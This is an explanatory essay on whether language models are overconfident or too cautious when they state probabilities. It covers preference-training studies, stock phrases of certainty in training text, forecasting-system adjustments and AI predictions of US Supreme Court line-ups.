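Post-training often relies on people who rate or compare answers, and two older studies suggest how this could make models sound too sure. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models summarize news articles, describe products and explain everyday tasks. They told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the raters. More assertive answers got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. That could mean that good answers sound more assured. But the researchers checked a sample for factual errors themselves, and found that raters missed more of the errors in assertive answers. In cautious answers, raters reported more factual errors than usual while the researchers found fewer, perhaps because these answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

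There is less evidence that models learn from this bias. Llama 2, whose developers trained it on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters punish doubt more than they reward certainty. They first tested a reward model, which learns to predict raters' preferences and then scores replies in their place during training. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged openings such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. The openings contained no answer that could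 be right or wrong, so the penalty must come from the hedge.

The raters' own choices showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Some of the rejected hedged answers may have been wrong. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chat models, 32% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of answers containing phrases of certainty.

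Training on such choices would teach a model to leave out "probably" more than to add "I'm certain". In a further experiment, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. The pundits in the Hamilton College sample also favored plain statements such as "X will happen", so a model could end up sounding like them without having copied them.

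Both studies are about prose, though, and raters who dislike hedges don't directly train a model to say 95% instead of 80% when asked for a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that preference training improved the calibration of stated percentages but harmed that of the model's underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer models and found that the calibration of stated percentages got worse as well. The effect on numbers probably varies with the training recipe.

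### Stock phrases in the training text

The other part of this view concerns the stock phrases a model learns from its training text. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) searched the Pile, a large public training corpus, for phrases of certainty and doubt. They counted how often such phrases appeared per million words in the Stack Exchange portion, which comes from a network of question-and-answer sites.

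| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The people asking for help used more phrases of certainty than the people offering it. Many of the phrases were not meant literally. In 34 of 100 sampled questions containing "I'm sure", the writer used it to admit ignorance or fit in with the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Of 100 sampled uses of "100%", 22 expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

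Text like this would teach a model that "100%" often appears near the word "sure", but very little about how often such claims are true. When Zhou and colleagues added "I'm 90% sure it's" to trivia questions, an early version of GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly only 57% of the time. The experiment tested how the model continued someone else's phrase, which may differ from how it chooses its own.

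Expressions of certainty and doubt vary by type of text. Ulmer and colleagues found that the figure 100 was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. The figure 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They also ranked phrases of certainty and doubt by how often they appeared in these texts and in the replies of six commercial models. The rankings were moderately correlated, at 0.33 to 0.53. For numbers, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. But phrases that are common in these texts are also common in most English text, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these sources.

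### Tracing stated confidence to particular texts

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth tried to find out which texts influence a model's stated confidence. They mostly used OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a factual question and then states the probability that its answer is correct.
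2. A keyword search of the training data finds ten texts that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply to it.
3. For each text, the researchers compute a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's representation of words would most affect how well it predicts the text. They do the same for the whole test exchange, and measure how closely the two directions agree. Close agreement suggests that learning from the text helped produce the exchange.
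4. They pair each of the ten subject texts with each of the ten confidence texts, and count how often each kind has the higher score.

The final measure is a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the subject text scores higher}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence text scores higher}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that generic text about confidence usually had more influence than text about the subject. Across five sets of questions, the ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for the smaller OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for an older model, OLMo-7B. Subject texts therefore had more influence in about 44%, 59% and 54% of the pairings. Only the 13B model's result fits the idea that stated confidence comes mainly from stock phrases, and the margin is modest.

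The ratio measures how often one group of texts has more influence than the other, but not by how much. For the 13B model, the subject texts had a higher average influence than the confidence texts. Xia and colleagues also warn that a keyword search misses texts that make the same point in different words, that one text can be about both the subject and confidence, and that ten texts per group is an arbitrary number. Influence estimates of this kind are noisy and sometimes fail to predict the effect of retraining the model without the text.

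The researchers also calculated the ratios without the stated probability, and they barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for the 13B model and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust. But if the ratio is nearly the same without the model's stated confidence, it can't explain much about why that confidence was 95% instead of 60%.

The study also doesn't measure the influence of commentary, because a text about the subject could be an encyclopedia entry or an opinionated column, and all the questions were factual. Later stages of post-training rarely moved a model's ratio from one side of 1 to the other, which suggests that pretraining largely determines which kind of text has more influence.

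### Components that raise stated confidence

Looking inside models gives more direct support for a general habit. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one, changed nothing else, and measured how the confidence rating shifted. They focused on cases where the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and identified the parts of the model responsible.

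Inflated confidence depended on a small part of each network. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's tendency to favor high confidence ratings over low ones. The most important components were largely the same for different kinds of questions. In the Qwen model, eight of the top ten components for one set of general-knowledge questions also ranked in the top ten for exam questions and for questions from Google searches. Weakening the top ten components reduced Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.49 to 0.11 on the first set and by about a third on exam questions.

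If the same components raise confidence on all three sets, the subject of a question probably has little effect on them. However, these were all factual questions with settled answers. The main models are also tiny by current standards, although a partial check on a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen the components, but they did not examine any base models, and the study can't establish where the components came from. Years of confident newspaper columns in the training text could equally have produced them.

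### What calibration on trivia cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the view that models absorb commentators' confidence. On trivia, most sources agree with the answer key, so a model that matches its sources is also calibrated against the truth. The same model could still repeat columnists' mistakes about a pending ruling.

Post-training could also amplify a leaning that a model learned from commentary. If 60% of columnists predict one result and 40% the other, a base model might give the first result 60% of the time. Training that rewards the more common answer could raise that to nearly 100%. Post-training would then have caused the excess confidence, but commentary would have determined which side the model favored. Commentary on a particular dispute can therefore matter a great deal even if the general-habit view is right about where overconfidence comes from.

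The stock phrases aren't independent of commentary either, because they come largely from web text, including the newspaper articles in which the figure 100 is so common. A model might learn from thousands of columns that people discuss public affairs with little doubt, and then take the same tone on a dispute that no columnist has covered. In that case commentary as a whole would be a cause of overconfidence, while commentary on any single dispute would add little. Raters could have a similar effect if they prefer confidence, as people do when they choose which pundits to follow.

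### What a general habit would predict

If confidence is a general habit, models should be about equally overconfident on every subject. They should be most overconfident where web commentary was most confident if they instead learn overconfidence from the commentary on each dispute.

Difficulty complicates the comparison, because contested questions tend to be hard and a general habit would show more on hard questions of any kind. A fair test needs questions that are equally hard but attracted different amounts of confident commentary, such as famous constitutional cases and obscure tax cases. Suppose a model is right about 60% of the cases in both groups. The views would then predict results like these, with invented figures:

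| | Average confidence on famous cases | Average confidence on obscure cases |
|---|---|---|
| General habit only | 85% | 85% |
| Absorption only | 85% | 60% |
| Both | 85% | 75% |

A study of famous cases alone would find 85% in every row, and couldn't tell the explanations apart.

Some overconfidence certainly occurs without commentary. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models attempted 10,000 reasoning problems of a kind pundits don't write about. Their average stated confidence was mostly above 90%, though their accuracy varied widely. But a general habit should also have appeared in the football forecasts, where ChatGPT's estimate of its own accuracy was almost exactly right.

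Ulmer and colleagues provide some evidence against the view that a model's confidence is unrelated to the subject. They gave six commercial models 100 questions from each of several MMLU subjects and found that the same model's calibration differed widely between subjects. Chance accounts for part of this, since even a perfectly calibrated model could show an expected calibration error (ECE) of around 0.1 if its answers to 100 questions were spread evenly over ten confidence groups. The subjects also differ in difficulty. Pundits are an unlikely cause of the variation, because exam questions have settled answers. The variation would support the idea that models absorb overconfidence from web commentary only if models were most overconfident in the subjects with the most confident commentary.

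Confidence can also change when the subject stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues had the models answer the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied greatly between roles, so any comparison between subjects would have to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

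## The view that models are too cautious rather than too confident

Some people who build forecasting systems find that language models are too cautious on open questions, giving 60%, for example, where the evidence supports 85%. If they are right, moving a model's forecasts towards 50% would make them worse, and confident commentary can't be making models overconfident in general.

A model may be too cautious because it has read many people who disagree, and its probability ends up near the average of theirs. That average can be too cautious when each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose two analysts start from even odds on whether a bill will pass. One has spoken to a senator and the other has seen a private poll, and each piece of evidence on its own justifies a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply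 the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%, while the average of the analysts' estimates is 70%.

This depends on the analysts knowing different things. If two columnists each say 70% after reading the same poll, a reader has no reason to go higher. Commentators on an election or a court case work mostly from the same public record, so averaging their views should lose less than it does in the example.

The averaging argument also involves much the same mechanism as the absorption argument. In the absorption example, 90 of 100 articles predicted without hedging an outcome that had a 70% chance, so a model that matched the split gave 90% and was overconfident. If only 60 of the 100 had predicted it, the same model would have given 60% and been too cautious. The direction of the error depends on whether commentary is more or less lopsided than the true odds.

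### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

The best evidence for excessive caution comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news separately and gives a probability, and a supervising model then looks into any disagreements. The last step moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because the researchers believe that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious".

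This step uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The system multiplies the log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, and converts the result back into a probability $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, or a probability of 0.81. The same multiplication raises a forecast of 0.90 to 0.98 (log-odds of 2.20 become 3.81), lowers one of 0.30 to 0.19, and leaves one of 0.50 unchanged.

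Alur and colleagues tested the adjustment on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines prediction-market questions with questions about datasets such as share prices. The average of the ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, and the adjustment improved it to 0.1076. The supervising model may account for part of the gain, since the complete system has the same score. But a variant without the supervisor scored 0.1085, so most of the gain seems to come from the adjustment.

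Stretching doesn't help every forecaster. Moving 70% to 81% improves the Brier score only if events given a 70% chance happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. For forecasts of 90%, the threshold is about 94%. The combined forecasts must therefore have been clearly too cautious on these questions.

It is less clear that the caution came from the language model. The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed multiplying log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, when combining several experts' forecasts, as with the two analysts. ForecastBench also has forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, about eight of whom answered each question. Their median forecasts would have scored best with their log-odds multiplied by 1.72, almost the same number. The best multiplier for the AI system was 2.27,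 so it was more cautious than the superforecasters. But much of the caution that the adjustment corrects appears to be a feature of group forecasts in general.

Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes the hedging. They don't test this, and it fits poorly with the evidence that post-training makes models overconfident on exam questions. They give two examples of o3's reasoning. In the first, o3 had to predict whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It found that the index rises in about 61% of months, and forecast 60%. The index rose, but 60% was a reasonable forecast. The second example is more convincing evidence of hedging. Asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, o3 lowered its answer from 98% to 97% as a hedge, even though the record had stood for 14 years. This raised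 its squared error by only 0.0005.

Neither example is a contested question, and few of the others were. Only 76 of the 498 questions came from prediction markets. The researchers also put together a harder set of market questions about politics, economics and technology, on which the complete system scored 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. But they compared the different adjustments only on ForecastBench, so the evidence that models are too cautious comes mainly from questions that pundits don't discuss.

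### Evidence of overconfidence

Nel's test on Kalshi questions points the other way. All five models were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified:

| Model | Average confidence in its answer | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
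| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

With 300 questions, Claude's gap could be due to chance, but the other four are too large for that.

Nel's main results look worse, with an expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.12 for Claude to 0.40 for GPT-5.2, but only Claude's ECE is usable because only its probabilities largely match its answers. GPT-5.2 seems to have mixed up "yes" and "no", which inflated its ECE, and three other models often seem to have made the same mistake. DeepSeek, for example, answered "no" 204 times but gave a probability below 50% only 42 times. The gaps in the table don't have this problem, because they concern the answer each model chose.

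Nel also concludes, largely from GPT-5.2's ECE, that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. The table gives this some support, since the three models Nel lists as using extended or enhanced reasoning have the largest gaps. But the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, and the reasoning models were better calibrated on the life-table questions.

Multiplying log-odds by the square root of 3, the adjustment that helped the Bridgewater system, would have worsened Claude's Brier score here from 0.227 to about 0.25. When Claude gave a probability above 90%, the event happened 70% of the time, and when it gave one below 10%, the event happened 19% of the time.

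Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested the adjustment on a newer model, GPT-5.1 with web search, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a second Bridgewater paper, written with researchers at MIT. On ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, the adjustment worsened the model's Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

This doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would lose about 0.007 from the same adjustment, almost three times as much as GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1 may have been calibrated, or even slightly too cautious. It could also have been overconfident if most of its forecasts were already near 0 or 1, where stretching hardly moves them. Lowering every probability by the same proportion improved the score to 0.1498, which suggests that the model leaned towards "yes", a bias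 that stretching can't correct.

### Why the results differ

The number of runs may explain much of the difference between the Bridgewater results. Alur and colleagues adjusted an average of ten runs. Yuan and colleagues also describe their adjusted forecasts as an average, but their score before adjustment comes from a single run.

Single runs contain a lot of random error. Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that each event would not happen. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs cut the gap to about 11 points and improved the Brier score to 0.1417.

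Random error can make a model overconfident in single runs. Suppose the evidence on a set of questions supports 75%, but the model gives 60% in half its runs and 90% in the other half. Only 75% of the events it gives a 90% chance will happen. Averaging the runs removes this overconfidence by giving 75%. But if the runs differ because they used different evidence, each run may be calibrated while their average is too cautious, as it was for the two analysts. The same model could therefore be overconfident in single runs and too cautious in a ten-run average. Applying the adjustment to GPT-5.1's ten-run average would have tested this, but Yuan and colleagues don't report doing so.

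Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a case in which the runs did find different evidence. His system ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model found that the site used static map images, predicted that these would take years to update, and gave a probability of 28%. The other four runs did not find this and averaged about 64%. The combined forecast was 57%, and the correct answer was no. Averaging had diluted the most useful evidence. But stretching the forecast away from 50% would have moved it to 62%, further from the truth, because the adjustment only helps when the forecast is already on the right side of 50%.

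Access to news also matters. Nel's models had none, while both Bridgewater systems could search. Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search on 64 live markets in August 2025. With search it scored 0.100, slightly better than the market price. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50% every time, so its final forecasts were much too extreme. The stretching step probably contributed to this, and 64 markets is a small sample. Even so, stretching can make forecasts worse when a system has no access to news, even if it corrects excessive caution in a system that does.

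Differences in the prompts are a less likely explanation. Nel told the models to be calibrated, and Yuan and colleagues warned GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. If these instructions had any effect, they should have made the models more cautious, so the overconfidence in Nel's test is harder to explain. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging.

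### Calibration by type of question

The mix of questions affects whether a model looks bold or timid. ForecastBench contains some questions that are almost certain and others that are close to a coin flip, as Murphy's figures for how often each kind resolves "yes" show:

| Question | Share resolving "yes" |
|---|---|
| Will a vaccine for a given disease exist by a given date? | 0% |
| Will a country's conflict events or deaths exceed ten times their recent average? | 0% |
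| Will a swimmer still hold a world record? | 99% |
| Will a company's share price be higher? | 58% |
| Will an economic indicator be higher? | 42% |

Because of the hard-easy effect, a model whose confidence varies too little would be too cautious about vaccines and swimming records and too sure about share prices. It would look too cautious overall on a benchmark with many questions like those about vaccines and swimming records. A correction that suits one set of questions may therefore not suit another. When Alur and colleagues fitted the size of the adjustment to a different set of forecasting questions, it improved results on ForecastBench only about half as much as when they fitted it to ForecastBench itself.

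The two Bridgewater tests also used different mixes of questions. Market questions made up about 15% of the set on which stretching helped, but counted for half the score in the test where it hurt.

Murphy reports that a single forecasting system tended to be "overconfident on polymarket questions but underconfident on dbnomics". Although DBnomics is a database of economic statistics, every DBnomics question in the test asks about the temperature at a French weather station. Murphy's system forecasts these with a simple statistical model, not Gemini, using past temperatures from the same time of year, so any underconfidence on them isn't evidence about language models.

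The Polymarket half of the finding is also ambiguous. Murphy's correction multiplies the log-odds by the same number for every source, then adds an amount that differs by source, so only the upward or downward shift can differ between sources. About 11% of the Polymarket questions resolved "yes", compared with 88% of the temperature questions. "Overconfident" may therefore mean only that the system's Polymarket forecasts were too high. Because most of those questions resolved "no", forecasts that were too high may even have been too close to 50%.

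Recalibration did not clearly improve Gemini's forecasts overall, although it gave small gains in early tests with another model, Kimi K2.5. The system also received the current market price for each market question, which probably helped keep it calibrated.

Tests that give models no news or market prices are more relevant to what the models absorbed in training. In Li and colleagues' 2026 test on Polymarket questions, a Claude Opus model had a Brier score, a measure of forecast error, of 0.193 on questions settled from mid-2025 on. Miscalibration accounted for only 0.012 of this, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between the model's forecasts and how often the events happened. The model's main weakness was that it could barely tell which events would happen.

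Li and colleagues describe the Claude models' forecasts as hedged, but they infer this from how similar the models' errors are. The errors would also be similar if the models were confidently wrong about the same events. Their calibration figure doesn't show whether the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious.

Scores also varied by subject, and the pattern differed between models. On 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. If the two were trained on similar text, commentary is unlikely to explain such a large difference. However, the sample is small, and this is one of the most striking contrasts among nine subjects.

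### What inherited confidence would have to explain

A model's calibration can change with the number of times someone runs it and the articles it can search, even though its training text stays the same. Attributing overconfidence to web commentary therefore requires forecasts from single runs, made without access to news, on questions of similar difficulty.

The account also has to predict when models will be too cautious. If a model's probability follows the balance of opinion in its training text, the model should be overconfident where commentators agree more often than they are right, and too cautious where they are split but the outcome is fairly predictable. This is more demanding than a prediction of general overconfidence, and none of these studies can test it because none recorded what commentators had said about each question.

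Share-price forecasts come closest to testing whether models absorb the confidence of web commentary. Financial commentary is plentiful and often confident, so a model that absorbed its tone should make bold forecasts about individual shares. Murphy reports that his system learned to stay near 50% on these questions, which is about the best anyone can do. But the system also received a statistical estimate close to 50%, so Gemini may only have been following that. Repeating the forecasts without the estimate would be an easy way to check.

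## Legal questions: predicting the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court decides between fifty and sixty argued cases in a typical term, which runs from October to early summer. Journalists and lawyers publicly predict the outcomes of the important ones, and the rulings show who was right. Forecasters predict the winner, each of the nine justices' votes, and the line-up, meaning which justices are on which side. A forecaster can get the winner right and the line-up badly wrong. Most of the evidence that language models repeat commentators' mistakes about the Court concerns line-ups.

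### The odds before anyone reads the briefs

The simplest way to forecast the winner is to pick the petitioner, the side that brought the appeal. Petitioners have historically won at least 66% of cases, according to Feldman. The Court chooses which appeals to hear and tends to choose decisions that several justices already think are wrong. In the 2024-25 term it reversed the lower court in 41 of 56 cases, or 73%, so a forecaster could have got 73% of the winners right by always picking the petitioner, without knowing anything about the cases.

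Experts have sometimes done worse than that. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, describes a contest over the 2002-03 term in which 83 law professors and appellate lawyers predicted cases in their own fields. They got 59% of the winners right. A simple program that used six facts about each case, such as which court it came from and what kind of party was appealing, got 75%. Players of the online prediction game FantasySCOTUS got 76% in 2024-25, only just above the result of always picking the petitioner. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, noted that a great many pundits forecast the Court's rulings and that the quality of these forecasts was unclear.

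The best single guess about how the justices will vote in a case is that all nine will agree. In 2024-25, 42% of rulings were unanimous. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this was below the average for the previous two decades. Only 9% of that term's rulings were 6-3 with the six Republican appointees in the majority. Epstein, Martin and Nelson calculated that Elena Kagan, a Democratic appointee, was on the winning side 84% of the time that term, more often than the conservatives Clarence Thomas (79%), Samuel Alito (76%) and Neil Gorsuch (76%).

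### Isgur's test

Sarah Isgur, who edits the Court-watching site SCOTUSblog, gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case in the 2024-25 term. She reports the results in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*:

| Line-up | Model's predictions | Actual rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 21% | 42% |
| 6-3 | 42% | 15% |
| Anything else | 37% | 43% |

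In cases with a political side, the model tended to predict a 6-3 ruling along ideological lines. Isgur's explanation, that language models "reflect our own thoughts back to us", is a version of the absorption argument. Pundits and news feeds describe a Court that splits by party, so a model trained on them predicts the same.

Isgur also says that language models are notoriously bad at predicting the Court's decisions. Her figures don't show this, because a model that wrongly expects three dissents can still name the right winner. Stiglitz cites a study by Haim and colleagues in which general-purpose models, given only a prompt, picked the winner in 76% to 82% of 2023-24 cases, slightly fewer than a human crowd did. In *Justice Alito*, a 2026 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Josh Blackman, the law professor who founded FantasySCOTUS, writes that AI agents are now far more accurate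 than the algorithm he helped build, which peaked at about 70%. He gives no figures for the agents.

The model used the wrong base rate for 6-3 rulings, which is a directional bias rather than overconfidence. If it gave 6-3 a slightly higher probability than any other result in those cases, it would have predicted 6-3 even with little confidence. Isgur's figures contain no probabilities, but they limit how confident the model could reasonably have been. It predicted 6-3 in 42 of every 100 cases, but only 15 were decided that way. Even if all 15 were among the 42, only 36% of its 6-3 predictions were right. An average confidence of 40% in those predictions would have been slightly too high, and 90% would have been far too high.

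Leakage probably doesn't explain this error. *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment with a language model as judge, warns of leakage in tests on published cases, but if Isgur's model had seen some of the 2024-25 rulings, its predictions should have been more accurate.

### The press's picture of the Court

Isgur's evidence about the media comes from the political scientists Boston and Krewson (2025). *Justices' political leanings got way more newspaper coverage after Scalia's 2016 death* covers every article that mentioned the Supreme Court in five major American newspapers from 1980 to 2023. Boston and Krewson counted the words "Democrat", "Republican", "liberal" and "conservative", which they call political frames. The average number per article tripled over the period. Much of the rise came when Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016 and the Senate refused to consider President Obama's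 nominee. A typical article had 3.22 political frames the day before his death and 10.48 the day after. The yearly average rose from 3.50 in 2015 to 5.30 in 2016 and stayed high.

Recent web text used to train models therefore probably includes many descriptions of the Court as political. But Boston and Krewson counted words, and didn't measure how many articles predicted party-line rulings or how confident those predictions sounded. The word "conservative" can appear in an article that predicts nothing, or in one that correctly reports a 6-3 ruling. Boston and Krewson also suggest that if the justices behave ideologically, reporters who say so are being accurate.

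Even accurate reporting could mislead a model about how the justices line up. A party-line ruling on guns or abortion gets thousands of articles, while a unanimous one on bankruptcy may get a handful. Divided rulings would therefore be heavily overrepresented in the coverage a model learns from, because of how much people write about each case rather than how confident they are.

Stillwell and Harrington found the same lean in a larger and cleaner test than Isgur's, covering every argued case of the 2025-26 term. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which all came out before the term began, so the rulings can't have been in their original training data. The models overpredicted ideological splits, particularly in politically salient cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. They also got many individual votes right simply because the justices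 often vote in their usual blocs, which made their accuracy look better than their understanding of the cases.

Isgur's explanation predicts the link with political salience, since commentators write most about politically salient cases. We would also expect the link if the models knew how such cases used to come out. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, although he is mostly describing specialized systems.

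The models' tendency to predict party-line rulings doesn't seem to reflect their own politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided since 2006. Most agreed with the Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because many of the rulings were unanimous or nearly so.

### Other ways to get the line-up wrong

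The Court's record in past terms, the obvious alternative to commentary as a source of the lean, explains only part of it. Unanimous rulings were more common in earlier years than in 2024-25, when they made up 42% of the total. A model that had learned the historical rate would therefore have predicted more than 42%, but Isgur's model predicted half that. Past terms could account for some of the extra 6-3 rulings it predicted. The six Republican appointees outvoted the other three in 9% of cases in 2024-25, which the Washington Times reports was below the average for the previous four terms.

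The expectation that the justices will split along partisan lines is often right in the biggest cases. AlterNet's *'I told you so'* reports that an AI-written draft opinion correctly anticipated the 6-3 conservative majority in *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 ruling that limited judges' power to block presidential orders nationwide. The legal commentary publisher CAFE notes in its review of the 2025-26 term that several important rulings split the same way, though not every big case did. A model may have learned a pattern that holds in a few famous cases and applied it to too many others.

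The briefs could also produce the lean. Each side's lawyers argue for the ruling they want, often in broad terms, and a model given both may treat the case as a choice between two legal philosophies. But the Court can agree on a point that the parties treated as secondary. Stiglitz gives the example of *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, where the justices avoided a potentially politicized question by unanimously deciding which court had jurisdiction. Stillwell and Harrington's finding about narrow, technical grounds fits this explanation and Isgur's equally well.

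There is also a purely arithmetical way to predict too many split rulings. Suppose the chances in a case are as follows:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unanimous reversal | 45% |
| 6-3 reversal, with the three liberal justices dissenting | 45% |
| Unanimous affirmance | 10% |

In a case where a unanimous ruling has a 55% chance, each liberal justice may still have a 55% chance of voting to affirm, and each conservative a 90% chance of voting to reverse. A forecaster who picks each justice's most likely vote will predict a 6-3 split. Each pick is sensible, but the split is less likely than a unanimous ruling. The forecaster has ignored that the justices' votes tend to move together. Many prompts call for a prediction for each justice, so some of the lean toward predicting splits may come from how people word the question.

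### A model trained on the Court's own record

Stiglitz built a forecaster, which he calls the Experience Model, that gets no commentary at all as input. It works in four steps:

1. For each case since 2010, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, the hearing at which justices question the lawyers.
2. Leading language models extracted features from these documents, such as the legal stakes and how often each justice challenged each side.
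3. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each justice's vote from the features, using about nine thousand votes in all and keeping the 2024-25 term aside for testing.
4. The model gave a probability that each justice would vote to reverse, and repeated simulation turned the nine probabilities into one for the case.

| Forecaster, 2024-25 term | Votes right | Winners right |
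|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |

An accuracy of 82% on 56 cases means predicting the winner correctly in 46, five more than always predicting reversal and about three more than the human crowd. This lead is small, and the crowd was better at predicting individual votes, though its members could read the commentary and wait until just before the ruling to predict.

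The model's calibration is more relevant here. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on votes was 0.058. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 on that many votes by chance, so there is little sign of overconfidence. The model's Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, which is easy to beat. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23.

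These results show that a model pretrained on years of writing about the Court, as Llama was, can give reasonable probabilities on Supreme Court votes after training on how the justices actually voted. Because of that pretraining, the results don't show that removing commentary makes a model calibrated. The language models that extracted the features may also have been trained on text about some of the 2024-25 outcomes, which could have influenced the features they extracted.

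The Experience Model also predicted dissents that did not happen. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court unanimously threw out a conviction for making false statements to a bank regulator, because the statements may have been misleading but not false. The model had predicted that Thomas and Alito would vote to uphold the conviction. Stiglitz suspects that it relied too heavily on their general skepticism towards criminal defendants and did not account for their commitment to the literal text of the law. If he is right, a model that learns only from the justices' votes can overestimate how partisan they are.

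The model made other mistakes like this one. In the term's unanimous cases, it got about 52 of 207 votes wrong. Stiglitz's table implies that it picked the wrong winner in three of those cases, while his text lists five. Even if it got all nine votes wrong in five cases, that would account for only 45 of the errors, so the rest must be dissents it predicted in cases where it picked the right winner. Nobody has published a comparison of how often the Experience Model and ordinary chatbots predict party-line rulings in the same cases. Such a comparison would help show how much of the lean toward those rulings comes from something other than the voting record.

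### *Chatrie* and *Trump v. Barbara*

*Chatrie v. United States* concerned a geofence warrant, which police used to get Google's location data for every phone near a bank robbery. After oral argument, Feldman recalls, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police keep using such warrants. The Court then ruled 6-3 that obtaining Okello Chatrie's location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, a result that one later account called somewhat surprising.

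About two weeks before the ruling, the National Law Review published predictions from three legal AI tools: CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Nexis Protégé. It had given each tool the main briefs, part of the case record and the argument transcript, and told it to use nothing else. All three predicted that Chatrie would win his appeal, two of them by 5-4 and one by 7-2. In both 5-4 predictions, two conservatives, John Roberts and Gorsuch, joined the three liberals. The predictions therefore matched neither the press's reading of the argument nor the party-line pattern that Isgur and Stillwell and Harrington found, even though the prompt asked for each justice's vote.

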